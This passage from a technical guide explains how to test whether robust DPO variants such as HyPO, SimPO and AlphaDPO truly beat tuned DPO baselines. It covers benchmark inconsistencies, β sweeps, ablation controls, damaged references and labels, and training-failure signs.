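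| Too few labels to justify confident preferences | LatentCP-DPO | The preference model's form, matching calibration data and the reference | A pilot run, calibration labels and unlabelled responses |
| Another model wrote the responses | DRPO | Either the estimate of that model or the preference model | A preference model and two or three new responses per prompt at each update |
| The reward or preference model is too simple | VRPO | The reference as the source of the responses | An auxiliary preference model and one more pair per prompt |

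## How to test whether a robust objective has helped

A robust objective can beat DPO on a benchmark without protecting the policy from a bad reference. It may push harder on every pair, or the DPO baseline may have used a poor β. Published comparisons often can't rule out these explanations, because their baseline scores differ by more than the gains they report.

### One baseline, two scores

Yuan et al. and Wu et al. report very different DPO scores for Mistral-7B-Instruct. The table compares more of their baselines, including KTO, which learns from single responses labelled good or bad. The Arena-Hard figures are raw win rates.

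| Method | AlpacaEval 2 LC, Yuan | AlpacaEval 2 LC, Wu | Arena-Hard, Yuan | Arena-Hard, Wu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.1 | 20.3 | 15.4 | 13.4 |
| KTO | 35.0 | 19.4 | 17.5 | 16.8 |
| SimPO | 38.4 | 30.2 | 20.5 | 20.1 |

Both training recipes use one epoch, a batch size of 128 and the same maximum length, but the tuning differs. Yuan and colleagues tried two values of β and two learning rates for DPO and kept the run with the lowest validation loss. Wu and colleagues tried three values of β and four learning rates and reported the best performance.

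Poor tuning of DPO can't be the whole explanation, because KTO shows the same gap and the Arena-Hard scores nearly agree. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the two groups' DPO scores are also within a point of each other on AlpacaEval 2. The cause hasn't been established, but it more likely lies in how one group generated or judged Mistral's AlpacaEval answers, or in the model files. Wu and colleagues had to rerun SimPO because the public Llama and Mistral models had changed. Yuan and colleagues reused some of Meng and colleagues' older checkpoints and generated answers with a newer version of the vLLM software.

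Scoring the untrained model first would catch such a problem early. In Wu and colleagues' pipeline, the untrained model scores 19.0, so DPO adds only 1.3 points. Yuan and colleagues don't report that score, so readers can't tell how much of their 35.1 comes from training.

This mismatch is not unusual. For Mistral-7B Base, *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports 5.1 for DPO and 4.3 for SimPO, while Yuan and colleagues report 22.6 and 27.3, which puts the two methods in the opposite order. Copying baselines from another paper is therefore risky. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025), for example, takes most of one comparison table from the SimPO paper and adds its own method's results.

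### Tuning can reverse a ranking

Liu and colleagues found that ORPO, a reference-free method, beat a DPO model trained with β = 0.1 but did worse than one trained with β = 0.01.

ORPO had not received the same attention, however. A later study by largely the same team as TR-DPO, *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025), moved ORPO's built-in SFT term into a separate stage before preference training. On Llama-3.1-8B, ORPO's LC score rose from 14.8 to 24.1, compared with 23.4 for DPO. In a second setting, giving ORPO its own β added about 3.5 points. The study also tuned eight methods, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each, and many reported advantages over DPO disappeared.

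Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared DPO with 19 variants, including a distributionally robust one, on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Each method had five runs with different random seeds, and the test was GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark. After correction for the number of comparisons, no variant was significantly better than DPO. But every method used β = 0.1, so this was not a tuned comparison. DPO's scores also had a standard deviation of 2.27 points between seeds. If a variant varied as much, it would need a lead of about 6 points to pass the corrected threshold, so the study can't exclude smaller gains. (The 6-point figure is calculated from the reported spread.)

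The ranking of methods can also change with model size. SimPO was the worst of five methods at 1.5 billion parameters, 10 points below DPO, but the best at 7 billion, 2 points above DPO. A hedge that works on a small model needs to be tested again at the size the trainer will use.

### What AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard can show

AlpacaEval 2 uses a GPT-4 model from November 2023 both to write the baseline answers and to judge. Liu and colleagues list two weaknesses of such judges: their verdicts are not always consistent, and they favor their own model's outputs. The length-controlled (LC) score removes the estimated effect of answer length on the verdict. This correction can be large, as with one method in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* that has a raw win rate of 36.7 and an LC score of 14.4.

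In 2024, the length-controlled score had a rank correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes. That correlation is across models of very different quality, so it is only weak evidence that the benchmark can separate two policies trained from the same checkpoint.

Arena-Hard's baseline answers come from a March 2023 version of GPT-4. Its usual score doesn't correct for length, but a style-controlled version adjusts for length and formatting. Style control can change how methods rank. In Wu and colleagues' results for Gemma-2-9B, DPO beats SimPO on the raw score (58.8 to 57.8) but falls behind it with style control (43.9 to 45.0).

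The two benchmarks can also give very different results. On Llama-3-8B v0.2, AlphaDPO beats IPO by 18 points on AlpacaEval 2 (58.7 against 40.6), but IPO is slightly ahead on style-controlled Arena-Hard (31.1 against 30.8). The best settings can differ between benchmarks, so tuning on one and reporting only that one would exaggerate the gain.

Both benchmarks are out of date in 2026 as absolute measures of quality. AlphaDPO's Gemma model scores 73.4 on AlpacaEval 2, but this is little evidence that a 9-billion-parameter model was a better assistant than GPT-4. A score that high reflects how well the answers suit this judge more than how good they are. The benchmarks can still detect large differences between policies that share a starting point, a judge and decoding settings. It is sensible to add direct comparisons by a newer judge from another model family, with the order of the answers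 shuffled, and to have people check a few hundred of its verdicts.

Tasks with checkable answers don't need a judge, but their scores can depend heavily on answer format. In Li's experiments, an untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% on GSM8K when the answer had to be in the required format and 62.9% when any format counted. A training method could therefore gain about 50 points by teaching only the format.

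### Tuning and controls

The first step is to tune DPO over a range of β wide enough that the values on both sides of the best one give worse results. Gorbatovski and colleagues' grid of six β values by four learning rates is a reasonable minimum. The robust objective should get the same number of trials. Settings should be chosen by evaluating newly generated answers to held-out prompts, not by validation loss, which is a poor guide to β, or by the final benchmark, which should stay unused until the end.

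The next step is to change one component at a time. For a method such as HyPO, which combines a clipped reference margin with other changes, the following runs would separate their effects.

| Run | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| DPO, tuned | The baseline |
| DPO with a constant margin | Pushing harder on every pair |
| DPO with the clip's increases shuffled among pairs | Pushing unevenly, without regard to the reference |
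| Clipping alone | Correcting the pairs the reference ranks wrongly |
| DPO with the better reference | The reference without the hedge |
| Clipping with the better reference | Whether the two gains add up |

The constant margin is the most important control, because an interval hedge reduces to a constant margin. If the control does as well as the hedge, information about individual pairs has contributed nothing. The constant should match the hedge's average effect. If reference margins were normally distributed around zero with the standard deviation of 46.69 mentioned earlier, clipping at zero would raise them by 18.6 on average, so a fair constant would be about 19. Yuan and colleagues tested a constant of 10 together with clipping, but not on plain DPO. Wu and colleagues' comparison includes a constant-margin control, because SimPO is AlphaDPO without the adjustment.

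### Damaging the reference on purpose

If a method hedges against a bad reference model, its lead over DPO should grow as the reference gets worse. A lead that stays the same at every level of damage, including none, suggests a general improvement in training.

One way to damage the reference is to fine-tune copies of it on data with increasing shares of rejected responses. Every policy should still start from the undamaged model, unlike in the two studies of damaged references described earlier. In one of them, *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, the proposed method's lead over DPO was large but did not consistently grow as the damage increased (10.4, 11.9 and 8.3 points).

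A cheaper way is to edit the stored column of reference margins directly, for example by subtracting 20 from a random 10%, 20% or 40% of them. Subtracting the same amount from every margin would be too easy a test, because a constant margin cancels it exactly. Separate runs should raise margins instead of lowering them. HyPO ought to recover much of the harm from margins pushed below zero and none from margins pushed up, and a result that doesn't fit this pattern would cast doubt on the explanation for its gains. (This test is a proposal, not a published experiment.)

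Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues deliberately damaged the reference, although both present their methods as remedies for references that mislead training. Neither group reversed labels either, which is a serious omission for HyPO because clipping may amplify label noise.

### Damaging the labels separately

Label tests should keep the reference model clean and reverse the labels on, say, 10%, 20% and 40% of the pairs. Dr. DPO, DPO-PRO and PORT have all been tested this way. Label tests should be separate from reference tests because wrong labels and an unreliable reference can call for opposite changes. A few runs with both faults then show which has the larger effect.

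Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) provide a good example of how to design the test in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. They trained a reward model on human preferences between summaries, relabelled every pair with it, and used the same model to score the trained policies. This "oracle" removes doubt about which label is correct. They then built seven training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying how often the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. The labels still matched the oracle's judgments, so the experiment tests biased selection of pairs, not wrong labels.

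Fisch and colleagues tried seven values of β, from 0.01 to 100, for every DPO variant. Their method trains the policy to match the reward differences predicted by a separate reward model. It beat DPO and IPO when the longer summary was preferred at most half the time, which was the harder condition because the oracle favours long summaries. An ensemble of five reward models with different length biases generally did best in that condition. When the longer summary was preferred more than 60% of the time, a single reward model did better than the ensemble, a change that testing at only one level of length bias would not have shown.

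### What to report

AlpacaEval 2's standard errors leave out variation between training runs. Given the spread across seeds that Li measured for DPO, two runs of the same recipe would differ by more than 3 points about a third of the time. Li also found that the seed had never reached the component that shuffles the training data, so runs that were meant to differ were identical. Before trusting a small spread, a trainer should check that different seeds produce different models.

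An evaluation should give the average response length in tokens next to both the raw and the length-controlled scores. Responses from Liu and colleagues' SFT model averaged 205 tokens, while those from their best DPO model averaged 359, so even a well-tuned baseline can lengthen answers considerably.

**KL divergence from the reference.** *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that performance commonly rises and then falls as the policy moves away from the reference. A comparison at one checkpoint may therefore measure the two methods at different points on that curve. Plotting quality against KL for every run avoids this problem, as *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) does for its full sweeps of DPO, PPO and a related algorithm. When the reference has been damaged, KL should also be measured from the clean model, because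 staying close to a damaged reference is not a sign of success.

**Results on pessimistic pairs.** Yuan and colleagues track the average policy margin on pessimistic pairs, but this is almost certain to rise under HyPO, which trains harder on those pairs. A better test is to split held-out prompts by the sign of the reference margin and compare the new answers in each group. The gain should be concentrated in the pessimistic group.

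### Signs of failure during training

Some problems are visible long before the final evaluation. These are the settings to try first.

| Sign | First change |
|---|---|
| Chosen responses keep losing probability | Stop earlier or lower the learning rate, then add a small SFT loss |
| Answers get longer but the LC score doesn't improve | Raise β, or reduce any added margin |
| A few tokens' log-ratios approach −10 or +10 | Raise β, or add a token-level KL penalty |
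| Text becomes repetitive or broken | Return to an earlier checkpoint and raise β |

A moderate fall in the chosen responses' probability is common in DPO, because the loss rewards only the margin. Fisch and colleagues analyse a simple model that ignores word order. As an example, its vocabulary could be "the", "film", "was", "good" and "bad", all equally likely at first, with "the film was good" preferred to "the film was bad". Training raises the score of "good" and lowers that of "bad" equally. By the time the margin reaches 6, the probability of the chosen sentence has fallen from 0.0016 to 0.00007, while that of "good good good good" has risen to 0.57. (These numbers are calculated here from their model.) Their analysis suggests that the chosen response loses probability faster when the two responses are nearly identical, so such pairs are worth removing if the fall is steep.

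The remedy also depends on whether the reference can be trusted. Fisch and colleagues add a penalty on KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which keeps the model from losing probability on text the reference would write. If the reference is suspect, an SFT loss on the chosen responses is safer. Yuan and colleagues tried weights from 0.01 to 0.5 for that loss, and 0.03 worked best.

Raising β has a similar drawback, because it brings back the reference's ranking errors along with its stability. A trainer who lowered β to limit the influence of a bad reference should try a lower learning rate or a shorter run before raising it again. With a borrowed reference, broken text may instead mean the reference doesn't suit the policy, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments with Tulu.

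If a new loss breaks the model at every setting, the code is the first thing to check, since an error as small as AlphaDPO's missing stop-gradient can cause this failure.
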